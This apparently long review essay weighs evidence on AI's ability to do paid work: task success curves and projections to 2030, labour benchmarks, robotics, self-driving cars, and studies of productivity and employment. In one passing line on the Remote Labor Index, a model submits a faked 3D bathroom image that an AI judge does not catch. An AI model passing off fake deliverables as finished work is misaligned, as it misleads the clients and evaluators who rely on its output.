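Of about 61,000 scores for the models' answers, 60% were 7 or higher, 49.7% were 8 or higher, and 27% were 9. Mertens and colleagues use 7 as their main threshold, but 8 is closer to what people mean by matching a human. These figures cover all the models, some of which were small or more than two years old.

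#### How success changes with length

The judges also estimated how long each example would take a person. Mertens and colleagues then fitted this curve to the scores of 7 or higher:

chance of success = σ(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T),

where σ is the logistic function and T is the time in minutes. (In hours, the formula would give a success rate of 71% for the median task, well above the 60% average that they report.)

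For a one-hour task, T = 60 and log₁₀ 60 is 1.78, so the expression in brackets is 1.02 − 0.48 = 0.54, which σ converts to 63%. For a 40-hour task, T = 2,400 and log₁₀ 2,400 is 3.38, so the expression is 1.02 − 0.91 = 0.11, which gives 53%. The predicted success rate is therefore only about ten percentage points lower for a task forty times as long. The curve for scores of 8 or higher gives 53% for the one-hour task and 42% for the 40-hour one.

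METR's curve is much steeper. Mertens and colleagues put its slope at 1.08, which means a 63% success rate at one hour would fall to 23% at 40 hours. If the curve is steep, a modest improvement in AI can quickly take it from usually failing to usually succeeding at tasks of a certain length, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, AI gets gradually better at short and long tasks together, like a rising tide.

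A steep curve makes sense if a long task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 10 steps in a row 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37%. The flat curve suggests that longer office tasks don't contain many more steps of this kind, or that people can accept work with a few small mistakes. The Center for AI Safety found something similar on the Remote Labor Index, where success didn't fall at all as the freelancer's working time increased. Agents could finish some long illustration and programming projects in minutes but couldn't transcribe a short piece of music.

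The true curve for text tasks may not be quite so flat, because errors in estimates of task length flatten a curve. However, Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's results. My main concern about the format is that it may not represent the work well. In many cases, a 700-word answer to a 150-word prompt may be only a plan or summary of what a 40-hour task would produce, and a model might write a convincing summary of a week's work without being able to do the work.

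 Mertens and colleagues note that the word limit may have hurt models on longer tasks, but that would make the curve steeper, not flatter.

Success rates by occupation ranged from 49.8% in law to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, with programming at 55.6%. The higher rate for repair doesn't mean AI is better at repairing lifts than at programming, because the screening removed purely physical tasks. A repairer's remaining tasks might include a written diagnosis but not the repair itself.

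#### The projection for 2030

Mertens and colleagues measured progress using only the best models of each period. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, these models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The rise was about the same for short and long tasks.

Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is faster than METR's trend largely because the curve is flat. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a model that improves by two points can reach the same success rate on tasks twice as long. For this reason, they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. The models' reliability was still limited, and the task length at an 80% success rate never exceeded about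 five minutes during the study period.

Their projection assumes that the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, keep growing by the same factor each year. In a rough version of the calculation, the success rate rises from 60% to 70% in 15 months, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of 1.56. After four more 15-month periods, in the third quarter of 2030, the odds would be 2.33 × 1.56⁴, or about 14, which is a success rate of 93%.

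Using the full data, Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will produce just-sufficient work on most text tasks 88–97% of the time, depending on task length. The projected range is 85–96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78–91% for better work. They think models might reach near-perfect success at average-worker quality by 2035.

Mertens and colleagues describe these figures as an upper bound because they rest on the assumption that progress continues at its recent pace. They think rising costs, physical limits on chips and slower improvement in algorithms could slow progress. The projection also extends roughly five years beyond about 15 months of measurements. A different type of curve gave similar results, which suggests that the projection doesn't depend much on the choice of curve, but this can't show whether the pace will last.

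The projection covers only tasks that passed the screening. Each of these tasks comes with the necessary information and requires a written answer. An AI that succeeded at 97% of them could still fail to find the right file, use a company's software or notice that a customer had asked for the wrong thing.

### Why the scores differ so much

The table compares the tests. Its last column gives the scores reported above, which are not always the latest. The MIT study's scores are averages over all 41 models.

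| Test | Tasks | How the testers judged the work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 assignments in 44 occupations, 220 of them used for the comparison | Experts chose between unlabelled AI and human work; a win or tie counts | 47.6% (September 2025), about 71% (GPT-5.2, released December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) |
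| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks in simulated projects | The work had to meet every criterion | 3% (June 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | Pass-or-fail or continuous scoring, depending on the field | 12% (November 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Regular work of Epoch AI's staff | Share of rubric items met; only 100% counts as success | 65% of items (October 2026) |
| MIT FutureTech | 6,648 O*NET tasks | Workers scored written answers from 1 to 9 | 60% sufficient, 49.7% as good as an average worker's (models from 2023–2025) |

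Missing context is the usual explanation for low scores, and it probably accounts for much of the difference between GDPval and GDPx. SemiAnalysis designed GDPx partly in response to this weakness of GDPval. But missing context can't explain why GPT-5.2 scored about 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, because the freelancers' briefs and files in the Remote Labor Index also contain enough information to do the work.

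The kind of work matters more there. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on activities shared by many professions, such as writing, web research and administration, which suit language models. Freelance projects often require the agent to produce an animation, a 3D model or audio, so it has to operate specialised programs and notice when the result looks or sounds wrong.

The gap is also wider than the difference between the two percentages. On the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer as good as the first should pass on most projects, since the evaluators ask only whether the work is acceptable and as good as the original. On GDPval, an equally good professional would win or tie only somewhat more than half the time. So 71% on GDPval is probably above human level, but the same score on the Remote Labor Index would probably be below it.

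The choice of judge can change a score by a factor of two or three. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it passed about as many of the older models' projects as people did. With newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch a fake like GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, and AI judges are bad at using 3D software for the same reasons that AI workers are.

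Human evaluators make mistakes too. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval. But two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would fail nearly every project. The agreement rate will be more informative now that models pass more often.

AI looks much closer to doing a job when a test gives partial credit than when it counts only fully acceptable work. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model has the same chance of meeting each one, independently of the others.

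| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average share of requirements met | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, so a model would complete more tasks perfectly than the table implies. Still, the table shows how Fable 5 could lead AA-Briefcase on the share of criteria met but complete only 3% of the tasks, and how Astra could score 65% from Epoch AI without producing anything Epoch AI's staff would accept unchanged.

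By the same arithmetic, a low acceptance rate isn't good evidence that AI is far from doing the work. When the success rate on each requirement rises from 80% to 95%, partial credit rises by 15 points, while full acceptance rises from 1% to 36%. Steady improvement in the parts of a job can therefore look like years of failure followed by rapid success. The jump on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year may be an early example, although larger budgets and better tools also contributed. But the last few requirements could prove the hardest, particularly if they depend on judgement, and acceptance would then rise much more slowly than in the table.

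## Physical work and the occupations that tests leave out

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index consist of digital work by design, and the MIT FutureTech study screened out purely physical tasks. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI can do the work of electricians, nurses or cooks. This gap matters most for the broadest version of the extrapolation argument, which concludes that AI will match humans at all paid tasks.

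### A map of what the tests cover

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* measures how much of the work in US occupations AI benchmarks cover. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and used a language model to match their prompts to similar O*NET tasks. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it. In October 2026 the benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%, and only 208 of 923 occupations had any covered tasks.

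The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, the highest share of any occupational family, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Twelve families of mostly professional, office and sales jobs contain 193 of the 208 covered occupations. The other ten families, which include construction, cleaning, cooking, transport and repair, contain 382 occupations, and the benchmarks cover only 15 of them.

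Some desk jobs are missing too. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, although language models could help with both. Mercor found that benchmarks are more likely to cover the tasks of occupations with large total wages.

Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The time estimates come from Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, who calculate each task's share of the day as

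share of time = frequency × duration / total of frequency × duration for all the job's tasks.

Suppose a massage therapist gives five one-hour massages a day and spends six minutes on notes after each. Writing notes is one of two tasks, or half by count, but it takes only 30 of the 330 minutes, or 9%. For real massage therapists, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that the tasks a language model could speed up make up 44% of all tasks by a common weighting but only 16% of working hours. The task frequencies come from surveys of workers. The durations are less certain because they are based partly on a language model's estimates of which of two tasks takes longer.

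Mercor has a commercial interest in these results because it supplies human experts to AI developers, runs its own benchmarks, and benefits if developers think they need more of both. The company also acknowledges that its list of benchmarks is incomplete and that this makes coverage look lower than it is. It left out benchmarks that leading models have nearly solved, and it wanted tests in which AI carries out work rather than answers questions, so the MIT study's thousands of written answers would probably not qualify.

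In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance when they mapped 43 agent benchmarks to US jobs. Most of the test tasks were in computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the test examples concern management, although they estimate that 88% of management work is digital. They classed only two benchmarks as physical. They think researchers favour work with clear instructions and results that are easy to check, which is the sampling problem behind the objection to premise 3.

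### How much work is physical

Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimate in the McKinsey report *Agents, robots, and us* that activities requiring physical abilities take up about 35% of US working hours. For about 40% of workers, including drivers, cooks and healthcare aides, physical tasks take up more than half the working day. These figures depend on what counts as physical.

Official figures describe the physical demands of jobs rather than the share of hours spent on physical work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strength levels*, only 30.3% of workers had sedentary jobs in 2025, which involve sitting for at least two-thirds of the day and lifting very little. Another 36% had jobs requiring medium strength or more, though lifting a 30-pound bag for a few minutes a day can be enough to qualify a job as medium. Workers spent 55.1% of the average workday on their feet,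 according to the bureau's *On average, workers spent 44.9 percent of the workday sitting in 2025* (2026). The bureau also reported that telework was available to 14.7% of workers, but that figure depends partly on what employers allow.

Roughly a third of paid work is physical in a strict sense, and a larger share currently happens in person. A pharmacist stands for 72% of the day, but much of the job is checking prescriptions and advising customers. A robot would need much less dexterity for those tasks than for an electrician's work.

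### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, people have evolved to be extremely good at both and don't notice how hard they are. Abstract thought, in his view, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard because we are still bad at it.

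Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that evolution must have shaped the brain's structure and its way of learning, because genes can't specify the brain's connections one by one. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the brain's connections could hold around 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much.

Erdil then compares the brain's computation with the computation used to train AI. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, it performs 10^23 to 10^25 in a billion seconds, or about 30 years. Leading AI models are trained with at least that much compute and far more data. Erdil concludes that where people still do better, the brain must have better learning methods, most likely for skills that evolved long ago and are important for survival. He predicted that AI would automate much of mathematics, programming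 and digital art before car repair, plumbing or surgery.

Progress in mathematics and code since then fits the prediction. But someone could have made the same forecast without Moravec's argument, just from knowing that the internet has a lot of text and code and that few recordings exist of the forces in a plumber's hands.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks and that it mostly reflects what AI researchers choose to work on. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks tend to be easy for one and hard for the other. Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around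 2012, when it improved rapidly thanks to neural networks running on graphics chips.

If robots lag behind people at physical work mainly because they have received too little data and attention, companies could fix that with money, and progress might be sudden, as it was in computer vision. If they lag because the brain has much better methods for controlling a body, more data will help, but robots may still need far more experience than a person does to learn the same skill.

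### How robots learn

A robot control model receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and often a written instruction, and it outputs movements. Developers usually train it by imitation. A person repeatedly steers the robot through a task, such as folding a towel, while a computer records the images and movements for the model to copy. Many recent systems are vision-language-action models, which start from a general model already trained on images and text. Such a model may recognise a pepper without having seen one in a demonstration.

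Demonstrations are slow to collect because somebody has to perform each one. A robot trained by imitation is also poorly prepared for its own mistakes. If its gripper drifts a few centimetres off course, the camera shows a scene that was not in the demonstrations, and the robot's next movement may increase the error.

Training in simulation costs less than training on real robots. A simulated robot can practise by reinforcement learning without breaking anything, and developers randomly vary the lighting, friction and object weights so that what it learns is more likely to work in the real world. But cloth, food and skin are difficult to simulate accurately. Developers also use videos of people at work, which are plentiful and show how objects move when somebody handles them. These videos don't record how hard the person gripped, so the model still needs robot data to learn which commands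 to send to the motors.

### Tests with new objects and new tasks

Four papers from 2026 tested robots in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions:

- *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested its own model, VLAct, on real robot arms, with ten attempts at each task.
- *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) is a low-cost benchmark that other laboratories can reproduce. One of the seven models it tested was ACT, an imitation method from 2023.
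- *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports simulated tests of π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence designed to cope with unfamiliar homes.
- *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) tested its own small model, LLaVA-VLA, on two-armed tasks in simulation.

| Paper | Model | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | VLAct | 92.5% (short tasks) | 82.5% (long tasks, partial credit) |
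| *VLA-REPLICA* | ACT | 18% | 8% |
| *Embodied Interpretability* | π0.5 | 0% to 100%, depending on the task | About 24% |
| *Rethinking the Practicality* | LLaVA-VLA | 40.3% | 28.6% |

VLAct's results are the most encouraging. It scored 82.5% on the long tasks with new objects, while a comparison model without its additional pretraining scored 47.5%, so the pretraining made a large difference. But the 82.5% counts completed steps, so a robot that always finished three out of four steps would score 75% without ever completing a task.

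The other results are much worse. On jobs such as putting bread on a plate, ACT succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts in familiar conditions and 3 of 40 in unfamiliar ones. In *Rethinking the Practicality*, the success rates of ACT and another older model fell almost to zero on real robots when the background changed and extra objects appeared. π0.5 took meat off a simulated grill every time but never succeeded at placing cups or fitting a peg, even though it had trained on those tasks.

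These tests were run in laboratories or simulations, and in a stranger's kitchen the objects, layout and lighting would all change at once. The percentages aren't comparable across papers, and companies may have better robots internally. Still, most of these models failed far more than one time in five, and a cleaner who failed even that often would soon lose their job.

*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* finds no fundamental reason why the complexity of tasks robots can do should grow much more slowly than that of tasks other AI systems can do, but it identifies no data that would establish a trend. It adds that manufacturing could limit the use of robots even if their skills improved as fast as software. Yee and colleagues report that advanced humanoid robots cost $150,000–$500,000 each and that most run for only two to four hours per charge. They estimate that robots using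 existing technology, including laboratory prototypes, could in theory automate 13% of US working hours. This is a little over a third of physical work, compared with about two-thirds of non-physical work for software agents.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is the physical skill with the longest record of forecasts. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have a fully autonomous car in a ride-hailing service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites a review by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders of 31 predictions that industry insiders had made since 1960. All 27 that could be checked by then were wrong.

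The essay's explanation is the "long tail" of situations that are missing from the training data, hard to describe or too dangerous to get wrong. A car can handle almost every mile and still be unfit to drive alone. If a confusing situation, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, occurs once in 100,000 miles, one driver might meet it every seven or eight years. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would meet it three times a day on average. The cars would have to respond safely every time, and early demonstrations couldn't show whether they would.

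Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026, with a fleet of about 3,000 cars (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). In September it operated in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) and completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, although it now drives nearly half its miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). In October it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

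Waymo is still a small business. At 500,000 rides a week, it would complete 26 million a year, about 0.2% of the 13.5 billion trips Uber reported for 2025. Waymo also operates only in areas it has chosen.

Narayanan considers self-driving cars much safer than human drivers, but he gives no crash rates. A fair comparison would have to match the roads and conditions, and comparing death rates would take a long time because American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles per death. US regulators have also investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and police or firefighters in San Francisco have sometimes had to deal with self-driving cars that got stuck.

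Both optimists and skeptics have misjudged self-driving cars. Optimists saw the cars perform well on ordinary roads and expected them to handle other conditions within a few years. Skeptics Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited AI drivers as a comprehensive failure, but Waymo now carries paying passengers hundreds of thousands of times a week.

Other physical work shares these difficulties to varying degrees. Homes and building sites probably present more unusual situations than roads, which have standard signs, marked lanes and shared rules. Plumbers and carers also touch things all day, whereas a car mostly has to avoid contact. Ordinary driving produces training data, but people have to collect robot demonstrations deliberately. However, many mistakes indoors do little harm, and a robot that has trouble with a towel can stop and wait for help, which a car on a motorway often can't do safely. Warehouses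 and laundries could therefore take less time to automate than taxis did, while lifting frail patients or repairing old wiring could take longer.

### What "all paid tasks" would require

For AI to match humans at all paid tasks, robots would have to handle thousands of physical tasks for which there are few AI tests and no established rate of improvement. General models help robots recognise objects and follow instructions, which supports premise 4. They may also speed up robotics research, but a robot that can recognise a leaking valve still needs other abilities to fix it.

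Nothing here shows that machines can't learn the work, and the lack of tests isn't evidence either way. Driving shows that persistent effort can eventually overcome a long tail of rare situations, though it can take a long time. More than fifteen years passed between Waymo's first road tests and its service in 14 cities. Even in those cities, Waymo has automated the driving but not other tasks a taxi driver may do, such as carrying bags to the door or helping a passenger out of a wheelchair.

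The difference between "most" and "all" also has a large effect on output. *Thoughts by a non-economist* describes a simple model in which a fraction ρ of tasks still needs people and AI makes the rest λ times as productive. If every task is necessary, total productivity rises by a factor of

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ) / λ).

The model concerns research, but the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for the whole economy. If people still do the 35% of hours that are physical and AI makes everything else ten times as productive, output per worker rises 2.4-fold. Even if AI makes everything else infinitely productive, the gain is only 2.9-fold. Any larger gain would require machines that also speed up the physical work.

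## What happens when AI is put to work

When an organisation starts using an AI system, the result depends on the rest of the work as well as on how well the system does its task. AlphaFold, image generators and coding models have been in use long enough for economists to measure some of their effects, which are often much smaller than one would expect from their test scores.

### AlphaFold in the laboratory

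In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins in a free database. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that laboratories have gone on solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate. Researchers seem to use the predictions to help with their experiments rather than to replace them. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* adds that experiments have quality problems too, so a prediction and an experiment together give more confidence than either alone.

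AlphaFold 2 had a larger effect on biologists who use protein structures but don't solve them. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no known structure before the release with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15–40% relative to the second. Kellogg Insight gives the example of a zebrafish reproduction laboratory that had identified an important protein but lacked the expertise to work out its structure.

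A comparison like this controls for anything that affects all proteins equally, such as a rise in research budgets. It can't show whether biologists did more research overall, because some may have moved from well-known proteins to neglected ones. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found other evidence of such a move in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. They tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out.

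Hill and Stein have so far found no sign that companies in the early stages of drug development are targeting the newly covered proteins. That may change, since drug development is slow. But drug developers need more than a protein's structure, and even AlphaFold 3 can't reliably predict how tightly a drug will bind to its target.

### Demand for illustrators

Image generators affected paid work sooner, probably because a picture is often the whole job. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that image-creation postings on a large freelancing platform fell by 17% after image generators appeared, relative to postings for work that depends more on manual skills. Their data cover only short jobs on that platform, so they don't show what happened to illustrators with permanent posts or regular clients.

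The fall came early, when generators were much worse than they are now, so clients evidently didn't wait for AI to match a professional. Somebody who needs a picture for a newsletter may prefer a mediocre one for almost nothing to a good one for $200. AI can therefore take work from people before it matches them, and it can also match them at a task without changing much.

### Experiments with programmers

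Software has the best field data, because programmers' tools record nearly everything they do. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and the developers took 19% longer on those tasks than on the ones without AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

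Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI tasks were simply harder. The developers also misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. But the trial was small, the tools are now old, and AI has less to offer somebody who already knows a project thoroughly.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Tasks took about 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, although both margins of error included zero. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, so they held back tasks they might have had to do without it. The follow-up therefore probably missed some of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR considered its estimates unreliable.

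### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

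AI may not have caused the whole increase, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred model is roughly

ln(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + 0.11 × A + 0.025 × ln(1 + L),

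where A is 1 if the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, and L is the number of lines of code the developer has produced with AI so far. At the level of use in April 2026, the last two terms add up to 0.38. Since e^0.38 = 1.46, the model attributes a 46% increase to AI.

Most of the 46% comes from the last term, the less certain of the two. Developers who get a lot done also accumulate more AI-written code, so L may partly measure how productive they were anyway. Two stricter methods, which estimate only the average effect after adoption, give 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

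The developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes also increased more than routine maintenance. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company increasingly relied on automated review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, but some faults take longer to appear.

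This company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had a lot of new code, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. Output rose 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where the gain could have been due to chance. The difference may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, got slower.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, developers did more than twice as much coding for each release (2.8 / 1.3 = 2.2). Some of the extra coding may have improved the products in ways that a count of releases misses. But companies earn money from software that people use, and by that measure the gain was far smaller than the rise in coding.

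### Use by firms and workers

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The figure was about 10% by late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the bureau began asking about use in any business function. A World Bank survey puts the US share at 42.7%. The first version of *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, puts it at 78%.

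These surveys differ in their questions, the firms they cover and who answers. They all count a firm where one person uses a chatbot the same as a firm that has reorganised a department around AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed US workers and described adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it.

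The surveys agree much more closely about jobs, finding little net effect so far. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier. According to Orrell's (2026) summary in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, the October 2026 revision of *Firm Data on AI* reports that 78% of all surveyed firms use AI, up from 69% in the first version. Executives reported a net effect on employment close to zero over the past three years. They estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years.

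Executives know their own firms, but they have to guess what would have happened without AI, and the developers in METR's study guessed badly. A net effect near zero can also result from gains and losses that cancel out. Surveys like these can rule out mass layoffs caused by AI, but they are much less reliable for detecting slow or offsetting changes.

Interviews can reveal some of what the surveys miss. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) describes interviews that Anthropic's economists conducted at 58 of the company's US customers. Only two firms had eliminated a role and dismissed somebody as a result, but two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut back on contractors. One financial firm ended its work with well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad, who would not appear in US employment figures. The firms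 aren't a representative sample, since all of them had already chosen to pay for Anthropic's products.

### Young workers

If firms respond to AI by hiring less, people starting their careers should be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University tested this using the payroll records of millions of US workers. Népszava's *Nem az AI viszi el a legtöbb állást* reports that, in their August 2026 update, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below the level expected from less exposed occupations. More experienced workers showed no similar fall. The gap came mainly from slower hiring, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy.

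A general slump can't explain this result, because it would have affected the less exposed occupations too. Something else that affected the exposed occupations at the same time could, and critics usually point to interest rates. Technology companies hired heavily while borrowing was cheap and cut back when rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Programming is one of the most exposed occupations, so a slump in technology hiring could look like an effect of AI. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed.

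*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) also found little sign that adopting AI reduces entry-level jobs. It covers 21,559 US firms, using records from the payments company Ramp. Firms that spent the most on AI increased their employment by about 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level staff by 12%. But firms that expect to grow can also afford to spend more on AI, so AI may not have caused the growth. This study compares firms, while the Stanford study compares occupations. They could both be right if heavy users of AI are taking on young workers while other employers hire fewer.

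Any effect is still too small to see in national figures. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, reports that US unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found small and mixed effects on employment and small effects on productivity in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. US productivity growth has picked up, but they think most of the rise began too early for generative AI to have caused it.

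### Long chains and slow checks

The effects are small partly because errors accumulate in long jobs. If a job has ten dependent steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets the whole job right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and someone has to check the work to find the failures.

Checking and redoing AI's work reduces the time it saves. Suppose a job has ten steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, so the whole job is right about 60% of the time. The job takes a person 60 minutes, checking the AI's version takes 20, and the person must start again if it is wrong. The average time with AI is then 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 minutes, a saving of 16 minutes. If AI got each step right 99% of the time, the whole job would be right about 90% of the time and the saving would more than double, to 34 minutes. But if checking took 40 minutes, the 95% system would take 64 minutes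 on average, longer than doing the job without AI. An AI system can therefore improve for a long time before it becomes worth using.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports on a European Central Bank survey in which 56% of workers who used AI said they completed more work. The rest most often blamed the time needed to check and correct the results.

Liability can make checking AI's work necessary even when errors are rare. A law firm is liable to its client for a faulty contract even if AI drafted it, so a lawyer still has to read the draft. The firm could stop checking if AI became reliable enough for an insurer to cover the risk cheaply, but establishing that reliability would take a long record of results.

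### Bottlenecks

Tasks that still need people limit the gain from AI in other work too, not only where the remaining tasks are physical. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory with a fixed budget that must do many different tasks to make progress. AI can do a share s of them, and it is C times as cost-effective as people at those tasks. How much the laboratory gains also depends on how far extra effort on one task can make up for too little on another. For a moderately strong bottleneck (θ = −1 in Jones's notation), the formula simplifies to

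speed-up = 1 / (s / √C + 1 − s)².

The table gives the speed-up for several values.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI 10 times as cost-effective | AI 100 times as cost-effective | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |

If AI can do half of a laboratory's tasks, even a perfect system that costs nothing only quadruples the rate of progress, because the laboratory still has to pay people to do the other half. A merely good system makes progress 2.3 times as fast when it can do half the tasks and 6.8 times as fast when it can do nine-tenths, which is a larger gain than the perfect system provides at half.

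AlphaFold 2 is extremely good at a small share of the tasks in drug development, so the model predicts that it will have a small effect. Programming also fits the model, because AI made code much easier to write and the company that He and colleagues studied then ran short of people to review it.

### Slow reorganisation

Firms can remove some bottlenecks by changing how they work, but this takes time. He and colleagues compare AI to the computers that businesses bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff. In their study, output barely changed when the company announced its target. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the estimated gain reached 100% only after nine months of use.

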